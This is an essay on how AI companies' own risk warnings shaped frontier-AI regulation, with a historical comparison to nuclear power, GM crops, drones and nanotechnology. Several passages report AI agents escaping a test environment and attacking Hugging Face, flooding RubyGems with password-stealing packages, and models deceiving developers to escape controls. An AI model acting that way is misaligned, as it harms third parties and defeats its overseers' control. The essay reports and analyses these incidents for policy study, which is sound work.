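In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter on artificial general intelligence, though few people outside the field read it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It feared that the final stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with another careful project, and help it, if that project came close to success first.

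The next warning got much more attention. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It worried that people would use the full model for deception, such as fake news, impersonation and spam, rather than that it could cause extinction. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and that they could not check its claims without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release had delayed public access to a model of that size by nine months at most.

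In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading companies did not pause. In May, Altman instead asked the Senate for regulation. He proposed an agency to license models above a set level of capability, safety standards that included testing whether a model could copy itself, and outside audits. One senator could not remember large companies ever pleading to be regulated, although Monsanto had made a similar request in 1986. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who had pressed MySpace over predators as Connecticut's attorney general, said Congress had failed on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

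Two weeks later, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement did not call for a specific law, and many of the other signers were academics. Since that year, OpenAI has also called for an international authority modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, with power to limit the "rate of growth in AI capability", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP article in The Star.

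### The call to slow down

By 2026 the companies were asking for limits on themselves. In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on AI's dangers, in which he wrote that "humanity needs to wake up" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In a passage that the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei argued that commercial competition would make it ever harder to focus on safety and that "the only solution is legislation".

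An accident followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking skills and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, or copies of the models acting on their own, were involved, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody was hurt. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the request.

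Employees went further than their employers. In September Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". His message got 142 million views on X. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years, but Coxon's set off a rush of demands in Congress for regulation. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stressed the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

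In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do far more damage. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

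The essay also explained why Anthropic had not wanted a pause in 2023. Amodei wrote that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that researchers now had models capable enough to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps.

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
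2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law restricts such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require its rivals to take it too. Leaders of other large AI companies soon supported the call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

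OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November 2026, exactly four years after it released ChatGPT. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

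Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about ten. Companies can compute perplexity easily, but two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in their ability to hack a network. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

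### How a company's promise becomes a law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In all three, the company promises to test whether a model could, for example, give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If the model could, the company promises to delay release until it has added protections against theft and misuse.

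Competition can spread such practices, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in it. This is an interested party's account of its own influence, but other companies did adopt similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would write such policies.

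A legislator can then require every large company to do what several already do. This is politically easier than creating a new duty, because the companies have shown that it is practical and can hardly claim it would ruin them. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that month. New York's governor then had her state's bill, the RAISE Act, rewritten to follow California's text closely.

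| | Company policies | EU model rules and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published by choice | Signatories give one to the EU's AI Office | Must publish one and follow it | As in California |
| Danger thresholds | Set by the company | Set by the company, for four named risks | Set by the company | As in California |
| Outside testing | Sometimes | Expected in many cases | Company must say how far it uses it | As in California |
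| Reporting incidents | By choice | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Stopping a model | Company promises to wait, but can rewrite the promise | European Commission can restrict or withdraw it | No such power | No such power |
| Maximum fine | None | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

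The European column combines two documents. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and will give them "increased trust". The four risks named in the code are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Three of them were already in the companies' own policies.

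The American laws let each company decide how much danger is acceptable and punish it mainly for breaking its own rules. The fines also differ. A fine of 3 percent of a $20 billion turnover is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

A law that enforces promises gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic split its policy in two, The Star reports. One part lists limits it will observe whatever its rivals do, and the other lists limits it recommends to everyone but does not promise to keep on its own. Anthropic had other reasons, including competition, so the law may have had nothing to do with the change. Either way, the California law lets a company change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

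The same process moved faster in 2026. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators on 12 September. The next day, Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions so far. He added in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could make every company accept them. By December, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed putting evaluators inside the companies, though they would work for the government.

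### Incidents that the definitions miss

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of the new reporting duties, which barely covered it. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for products with a fixed purpose and didn't change it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only computer systems may not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

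OpenAI reported the attack to the EU, but not an incident two months earlier, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. The EU's original description of AI as a product that might injure somebody, which the Commission proposed five years ago, still affects which incidents regulators hear about.

SB 53 has a similar gap for a different reason. It was written to address catastrophes, which it defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to LawAI, a company must report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if somebody is hurt. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge. A company might therefore not have to report an agent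 that escapes and attacks another company. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a better definition.

### What the companies lobbied against

Altman publicly asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but *Time* reported that June that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU the year before, arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. The final AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. The French, German and Italian governments, two of which had promising AI companies to protect, also wanted lighter regulation, with codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models.

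California's SB 1047 was a harder test of the companies' warnings because it resembled what they had been asking for. The 2024 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire auditors. The state could have sued them if carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Anthropic objected to letting the state penalise companies before any harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he stopped short of endorsing it.

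Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The bill asked developers to assess beforehand what harm a model could do. In a related objection, Wang and Barocas doubt that anyone can do this reliably for a system with no particular task.

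SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, had no audit or shutdown requirements and no liability for disasters. Its remaining provisions were close to what the companies already did. The political fight continued anyway. Brockman has given heavily to a campaign fund called Leading the Future, and Fortune (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was thought to be a force behind it. In November 2025 the fund chose the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as its first target. A year later Brockman was asking every company to accept limits on superintelligence.

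Anthropic's record also became harder to defend in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found that the bill required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The bill would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the bill would probably make dangerous models harder to block.

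Anthropic replied that it would revise its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." Hashim does say the draft has good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. In November, Amodei proposed stronger principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Washington resists, then writes bills

The federal government had little interest in the companies' warnings in 2025. On taking office in January, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring companies to report safety tests of their largest models. The administration's AI plan that year removed regulations and tied some funding to how friendly a state's rules were to AI, according to the AGORA policy database's *2025 AI Action Plan*. The House voted to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected this by 99 votes to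 1. In a 2026 framework, the White House again asked for federal law to override state AI laws and rejected any new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* lists the framework as not enacted.

By June 2026 both the companies and some legislators wanted a federal law, partly to replace the states' laws. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June that would write the main features of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

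The Hugging Face attack changed what legislators asked for. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That week a coalition of campaign groups told the Senate's leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that the government, "not AI companies", must set binding standards.

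President Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document in which they promise internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser on AI, treated it as a success. The White House has since given companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

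As of 4 December 2026, three serious bills were before Congress, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
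| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, even for models used only inside the company |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and would let the government limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". OpenAI used almost the same words in 2023, though this does not prove that the idea came from OpenAI. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of it would take 18 months to come into force. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas in June even the bipartisan draft proposed to suspend them.

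### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in rules that would sideline its competitors, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has argued much the same. They are right only if the companies' warnings lead to regulation, the regulation hurts smaller rivals more than the leaders, and the companies are warning for that reason. Both critics also think the danger is exaggerated, which is a separate claim because a self-interested warning could still be true.

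There is fair evidence that company practice has shaped the regulation, especially SB 53, but it is much less clear that the rules hurt small rivals. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the RAISE Act has a similar threshold. The original FRONTIER Act also set duties by size and, as one sponsor put it, covered "only the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A start-up that has no duties under these laws gains a small advantage from them.

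The threshold doesn't help companies that grow past it, and the rules would burden them more than the industry's leaders. If an audit costs $5 million, it takes 1 percent of annual revenue from a company that brings in $500 million and 0.01 percent from one that brings in $50 billion. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, also feared that SB 1047 would make them liable for what other people did with their models.

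Limits on pace fit the charge of self-interest better than safety plans do. If every company has to slow down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure, but a competitor would suspect that pacing protects the leader's advantage. Altman and Brockman's limits could have the opposite effect, since they would bind the leading model first and let others catch up.

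The companies' motives are the hardest part to establish. Their lobbying fits an ordinary form of capture, in which companies accept regulation but try to choose a lenient version and block stricter ones. It fits less well with a plan to crush rivals through heavy rules, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which offered a good opportunity to do that, and Anthropic's draft did not ask for heavy rules. Anthropic has also had little success in capturing the federal government. In March 2026 the Defense Department began removing its products after it refused to allow their use in domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. One judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while an appeals court upheld the exclusion.

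LeCun and Sacks have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models for years and stood to lose from rules on open models, and Sacks has long invested in technology companies. These interests don't refute their argument, just as Anthropic's don't refute its warnings.

### The charge of marketing

Other critics think the warnings are advertising. A company that calls its product dangerous also suggests that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, and they sharpened their warnings about recursive self-improvement in the same weeks. The academic Gary Marcus told AFP that their talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Marcus was not denying that AI is dangerous. He had sat beside Altman at the 2023 hearing and had also asked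 for regulation.

The timing of these warnings is suspicious, but a sales motive can't explain the ones made when there was much less to sell. Altman gave his before OpenAI existed, and in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, Amodei helped write a paper on preventing AI accidents. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is poor evidence for or against a sales motive. American companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks, so their lawyers would want such a sentence even if nobody hoped it would impress the market.

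Giving up something valuable would be better evidence of the companies' sincerity. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". Altman has also delayed the company's stock market listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and AFP found that both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks.

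Many people with no AI product to sell give the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has spent years warning about them from a university in Montreal. In October 2026 Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, which goes against those companies' interests. Experts still disagree, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fears are overblown. But because of these independent warnings, exposing a company's motives would not settle whether the danger is real. Bengio's advice also shows that someone can believe the companies' warnings and still reject their conclusion that they should build the technology themselves.

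## Whether the first account changes later regulation

AI executives asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023, and in September 2025 California wrote parts of their companies' safety policies into law. Social media companies promoted their products instead, and more than twenty years later Congress still has not passed a comprehensive law on social media. The contrast suggests that whoever first describes a technology's risks affects how governments regulate it. To show this, an analyst would need evidence that the first account shaped who regulates the technology and how, and that the regulation would have been different if someone else had described the risks first.

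### The cases side by side

The table shows how many years passed between an early account of the risks, one that reached a wide public or lawmakers, and the main rule that followed.

| Technology | Who spoke first | What they did | Main rule that followed | Years between | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Atomic Energy Commission, 1954 | Reassured | Law splitting the Commission, 1974 | 20 | Pressure for faster licensing after the oil embargo |
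| Recombinant DNA, US | Molecular biologists, 1974 | Warned about their own work | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 2 | NIH's control of research money |
| GM crops, US | Monsanto to officials, critics to the public, 1986–87 | Monsanto sought reassurance from government rules | Labelling law, 2016 | About 30 | Vermont's own labelling law |
| GM crops, EU | Campaigners, 1996 | Warned, while sellers told shoppers little | Stricter directive, 2001 | 5 | BSE and competition among supermarkets |
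| Drones, US | Civil liberties groups, 2011 | Warned about surveillance, while the industry stayed silent | Part 107, 2016, without privacy rules | 5 | The FAA's existing duty to keep flying safe |
| Social media, US | State and federal officials, 2005–06 | Warned about predators, while companies promoted | No comprehensive federal law; states' settlement with Meta, 2026 | About 20 | Section 230 |
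| Frontier AI, US | AI companies, 2023 | Warned about their own products | California's SB 53, 2025 | 2 | ChatGPT's success and warnings from independent scientists |

Of the seven cases, the two in which developers warned about their own work had the shortest delays before rules followed. If the delays fell in random order, this would happen one time in 21. That would be fairly good evidence if somebody had chosen the dates and the "main rules" before looking at the result.

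The pattern would change with other reasonable choices of law or starting date. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA and has not yet passed one on frontier AI, so if only federal laws counted, those two warnings would move from the fast end of the table to the slow end. Choosing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as the main nuclear law would cut the nuclear figure from 20 years to three. The European figure would also change with an earlier starting date. *Go Mobilize*, a history of the protests against GM crops written to draw lessons for AI campaigners, reports that the German Green Party and other groups were questioning the crops' safety in the 1980s. If the count started then, the main law would be the 1990 directive, which governments adopted before most Europeans had an opinion on the subject.

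### Holding the crop or the country constant

Comparing closely matched cases is more useful than the table. In the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill described in 1843, an investigator finds two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If their outcomes differ, that one respect is probably a cause. Countries never match so closely, but the method can still rule out some explanations. The EU required special approval and labels for Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybean, and the United States did not. The plant was the same in both places, so its properties can't be the whole reason for the different rules.

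The American government argued that Europe was ignoring science and brought a case at the World Trade Organization in 2003. Jasanoff (2008), in *Trading Uncertainties*, recounts that a panel ruled against the EU in 2006, finding that the moratorium had been unlawful and that several countries had banned approved products without the required risk assessment. The ruling did not explain why Europeans had wanted the bans. Jasanoff thinks no single explanation can, whether protectionism, economic interest or public misunderstanding of science.

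Another approach is to compare technologies within one country. Britain was more permissive than its neighbours about cloning and research on human embryos, but its public was especially hostile to GM crops, so a general British attitude to biotechnology can't explain both. The philosopher Mary Warnock was a trusted early speaker on embryo research, and her committee laid the ethical foundations for a 1990 law. Nobody with similar standing introduced the British to GM food. That fits the idea that early speakers matter, but embryo research also promised medical benefits, and BSE had damaged trust in what officials said about food.

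Jasanoff's work on the United States contains better evidence that early speakers influence later regulation. Leading molecular biologists, including Nobel laureates, gave the early American account of biotechnology's risks and described genetic engineering as precise and predictable. That description supported the decision to regulate products rather than the process used to make them. British officials also listened to ecologists and environmentalists, who raised a wider range of uncertainties, and Britain regulated the process.

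But each country's institutions helped decide who would be heard. According to Jasanoff, American officials give most weight to an expert's professional standing, while the British tradition is to bring together trusted people from different fields. If so, the institutions that later wrote the rules may have partly caused the differences between the early accounts. Jasanoff says only that the scientists' views "converged with and strengthened" a policy that the American preference for markets already favoured.

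### Movements, accidents, statutes and costs

*Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) explains the same gap through organised interests. In Europe, public outrage strengthened campaign groups, which could press their case at several levels of government. Their campaigns also helped split producers, some of whom had more to fear from angry shoppers than others. In the United States, the public was less angry, centralised policymaking largely shut campaigners out, and farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers stayed united.

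This last point is surprising, because American opponents of nuclear power had found plenty of courts and congressional committees willing to hear them. A country's openness to critics evidently varies by issue. Lynch and Vogel, in the paper Just Food summarised, note that agriculture and food agencies led American policy on GM crops. Their officials already worked closely with farmers and food companies, so campaigners started at a disadvantage whatever the first account had been.

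Trigger events are a second rival explanation for later regulation. *Go Mobilize* lists BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, among the events that turned Europeans against GM food, although neither showed that the food was harmful. Several countries banned EU-approved GM crops that year. This history draws on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, and its writer has taken part in AI protests.

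*Go Mobilize* also suggests that opposition was already particularly strong in the five countries that blocked approvals in June 1999. If so, trigger events would explain the moratorium's timing better than its existence. Opposition was already that strong in Denmark, but in the 1996 Eurobarometer, about half of Greeks and Italians with an opinion still supported GM food, so something changed people's minds in those countries after the crops arrived.

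People have to interpret an accident before it can change a law. National journalists largely ignored the 1966 reactor accident near Detroit but not Three Mile Island. The second accident was much worse, but by then critics had also spent a decade explaining what such an accident would mean. Frames and trigger events may therefore work together, so it is misleading to ask how much of a law each one caused.

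Existing statutes are the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, because a law passed before a technology existed can't be a result of how anyone described that technology. Section 230 was eight years old when Facebook opened. The FAA's duty to prevent collisions was even older when civil liberties groups asked the agency to protect privacy from drones. In both cases, the existing law left critics with a remedy that did not fit their complaint.

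Costs matter too, though they explain investment, such as the collapse in American reactor orders, better than they explain regulation. Countries also differ in how they weigh costs when they write rules. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pesticides in drinking water. American regulators set a limit for each pesticide after considering its toxicity and the cost of removing it. The EU applies the same limit, 0.1 micrograms per litre, to almost all of them. This difference covers dozens of chemicals, so it can hardly depend on who first warned about each one.

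### Five technologies and sixteen combinations

Suppose four yes-or-no factors affect regulation: whether the developer warned first, whether there was a trigger event, whether an older law already applied, and whether an organised movement opposed the technology. These factors can combine in 16 ways. Nuclear power, genetic engineering, drones, social media and frontier AI cover at most five of the combinations, which leaves at least 11 without an example. Splitting genetic engineering into GM crops and recombinant DNA covers only one more.

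To isolate the effect of a warning, an analyst needs two cases that differ in the warning but match on every other factor. Four yes-or-no factors, including the warning, make 16 combinations, and each combination has only one such match among the other 15. Five cases make ten pairs, so if the cases fell at random into five different combinations, the expected number of useful pairs would be 10/15, or about 0.67. Adding cost as a fifth factor would double the combinations to 32 and cut the expected number to about 0.32. Clahsen and colleagues review eight frameworks for explaining why countries regulate risks differently, and taking just one yes-or-no factor from each would make 256 combinations.

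Recombinant DNA and American GM crops are probably the closest to a matched pair, because they involve the same basic technique in the same country. Scientists warned about recombinant DNA, and it got strict guidelines within two years. Companies told shoppers little about GM crops, which went on sale under light rules. But the first case partly led to the second, which weakens the comparison. By the time companies had crops to sell, scientists could point to years of safe experiments, which helped to justify the light rules.

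### How a small risk becomes a large controversy

Another problem is that all these technologies became controversial. If early warnings often lead to nothing, we could not learn this by studying only famous controversies. The comparison needs a technology whose dangers got wide attention early but which caused no major public controversy.

Researchers looking for cases where the first account of a risk changed later regulation often use the framework proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988). The paper tries to explain why people sometimes react strongly to a risk that experts consider minor and ignore one that experts consider serious. It compares information about a risk to a signal passing through a series of relays, called amplification stations. These can be scientists, agencies, journalists, campaign groups or friends. Each station passes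 on some of the information, drops the rest and may add symbols or judgments of its own.

Amplification happens first in what people hear and then in how they respond. They may protest, stop buying a product or demand new rules, and those responses in turn affect insurance costs, regulation and other technologies. Kasperson and colleagues used Three Mile Island as an example. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules and greater opposition to reactors, and may have increased concern about chemicals and genetic engineering. The opposite is attenuation, in which people pay less attention to a risk than experts think they should, as with radon gas in homes or driving without a seat belt.

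In another of their examples, from 1984, the Environmental Protection Agency examined ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was already worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol also released the chemical into the air. Politicians and reporters therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but not from air. The agency's first account narrowed the debate to the risks that already worried the public.

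The framework has an obvious weakness, because it fits either outcome. A risk counts as amplified if a controversy follows and as attenuated if nothing happens. In their review of later research, *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) call the approach a conceptual framework, not a theory. They acknowledge critics who say that it can't be tested and is useful, at most, for describing events afterwards. The framework has some statistical support. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification and attenuation substantially shaped the social and economic effects. That finding leaves open whether the first station in the chain matters more than the later ones.

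### Nanotechnology, the controversy that did not arrive

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of about 100 nanometres or less, where familiar substances can behave in new ways. In the book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, one of the field's earliest promoters, imagined tiny machines that copied themselves until they had turned all living things into "grey goo". *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* dates public awareness of the idea to 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, discussed it in *Wired* magazine. Michael Crichton then wrote a thriller about it, *Prey*.

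Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) reported that many scientists feared the public would reject nanotechnology as Britain had rejected GM food. The following year, a report from Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering pointed to possible parallels with biotechnology and nuclear power. It recommended that regulators treat substances in nano form as new chemicals. *Nanotoxicology*, a scientific review, urged researchers and producers to discuss the risks openly before the products spread, to avoid what had happened to GM crops.

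The sociologist Arie Rip thought these fears were exaggerated. *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* summarises his argument that people in the field believed every new technology goes from "wow" to "yuck", with GM crops as their main example. Rip doubted that GM crops had followed this pattern, and thought nanotechnologists imagined far more public fear than surveys found. Some insiders worried that a film of *Prey* would turn people against their work.

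The backlash still hadn't come by 2011. In *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*, Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011) wrote that conditions had seemed right for social amplification, but that nanotechnology might instead be an attenuated hazard. In 11 surveys, more than half of participants knew "nothing at all" about it. Respondents rated its benefits above its risks in seven of nine surveys, though on average 44 percent were unsure.

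Pidgeon and colleagues found several differences between the response to nanotechnology and the GM controversy. No accident or scandal had been large enough to keep journalists interested. British and American news outlets reported very little on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks from 2000 to 2009, and when they did, scientists usually raised the risks, not campaigners. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace tried to stay involved in the discussions. Many people also seemed to judge nanotechnology by their general belief that new technology usually benefits society.

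An alarming first account was therefore not enough to produce a public controversy. One good explanation is the absence of a trigger event. Another is that nanotechnology covers products as different as sunscreen and computer chips, so there was no single thing to oppose. Many of its promoters had also watched the GM dispute and tried to avoid repeating it, so this case was not independent of the others either.

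The public may also have been calm because people did not know which products contained nanomaterials. *Regulatory assessment of nano-enabled health products in public health interest* cites a 2020 survey for the European Chemicals Agency in which 62 percent of people thought a product less safe once they knew it contained nanomaterials. Pidgeon and colleagues had already warned that food would probably be an exception to the public's generally favourable opinion.

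In 2009 the EU adopted rules requiring cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials and to notify the European Commission of certain products that contain them. Officials acted without pressure from mass protests, so a study that used public controversy as a proxy for regulation would get this case wrong.

### Four technologies that went wrong

Andrews worked in the opposite direction, starting with technologies that had caused unexpected harm: drones, Facebook's News Feed, the sedative thalidomide, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators. Andrews asked which methods, such as analogy, projection from known science, discussion, or small trials, could have revealed the harm earlier.

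Discussion and reflection seemed somewhat more useful than analytical methods. Projection often worked, but rarely in time. CFCs were developed and patented between 1928 and 1930, and by 1971 scientists were finding them everywhere in the atmosphere. The next year, 19 companies set up a panel to study their ecological effects. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out the worst of them in 1987, 13 years after that warning and 57 years after the patents. An earlier and more candid statement from the manufacturers would have helped little, because nobody yet knew the danger.

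Thalidomide gives a clearer comparison, although Andrews did not set out to test the effect of who spoke first. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in 1957 as a sedative with fewer side effects than its rivals. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of children. The company ignored early reports of harm, and German regulators did not stop it from selling the drug without a prescription. In the United States, a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the safety data before any sale. None of them was satisfied, and they delayed approval until the applicant withdrew. The seller could have given the public in both countries the same reassuring account, but American officials had the power to wait for better evidence.

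Andrews calls the findings suggestive and mostly reinterprets earlier histories. All four cases are failures, so the study can't show how often the same methods gave false alarms or how often companies anticipated a problem and quietly fixed it. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, compared protest movements across several technologies after only two to four hours of research on each. Surveys this brief can suggest explanations but can't show which is correct.

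### Whether, when, where and in what form

An early account of risk could affect whether a government regulates at all, when it acts, which body takes charge or what the rules say. The evidence is weakest for an effect on whether it regulates at all. Europe regulated GM organisms before most people had heard of them, and it regulated nanomaterials without a great controversy. The FAA would have regulated drones no matter who first described their risks. Recombinant DNA is the most plausible exception, since no accident or public campaign was forcing the NIH to act in 1974. But other scientists had similar worries and might have raised them.

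The evidence on timing is better, though it again comes mainly from recombinant DNA, where the NIH acted quickly on the biologists' own proposals. Reassurance may delay regulation, as when the Atomic Energy Commission kept its 1965 accident estimates from critics. But trigger events often matter more. AI companies had warned Congress for three years without result, yet within five months of the Hugging Face attack, Congress was considering three serious bills.

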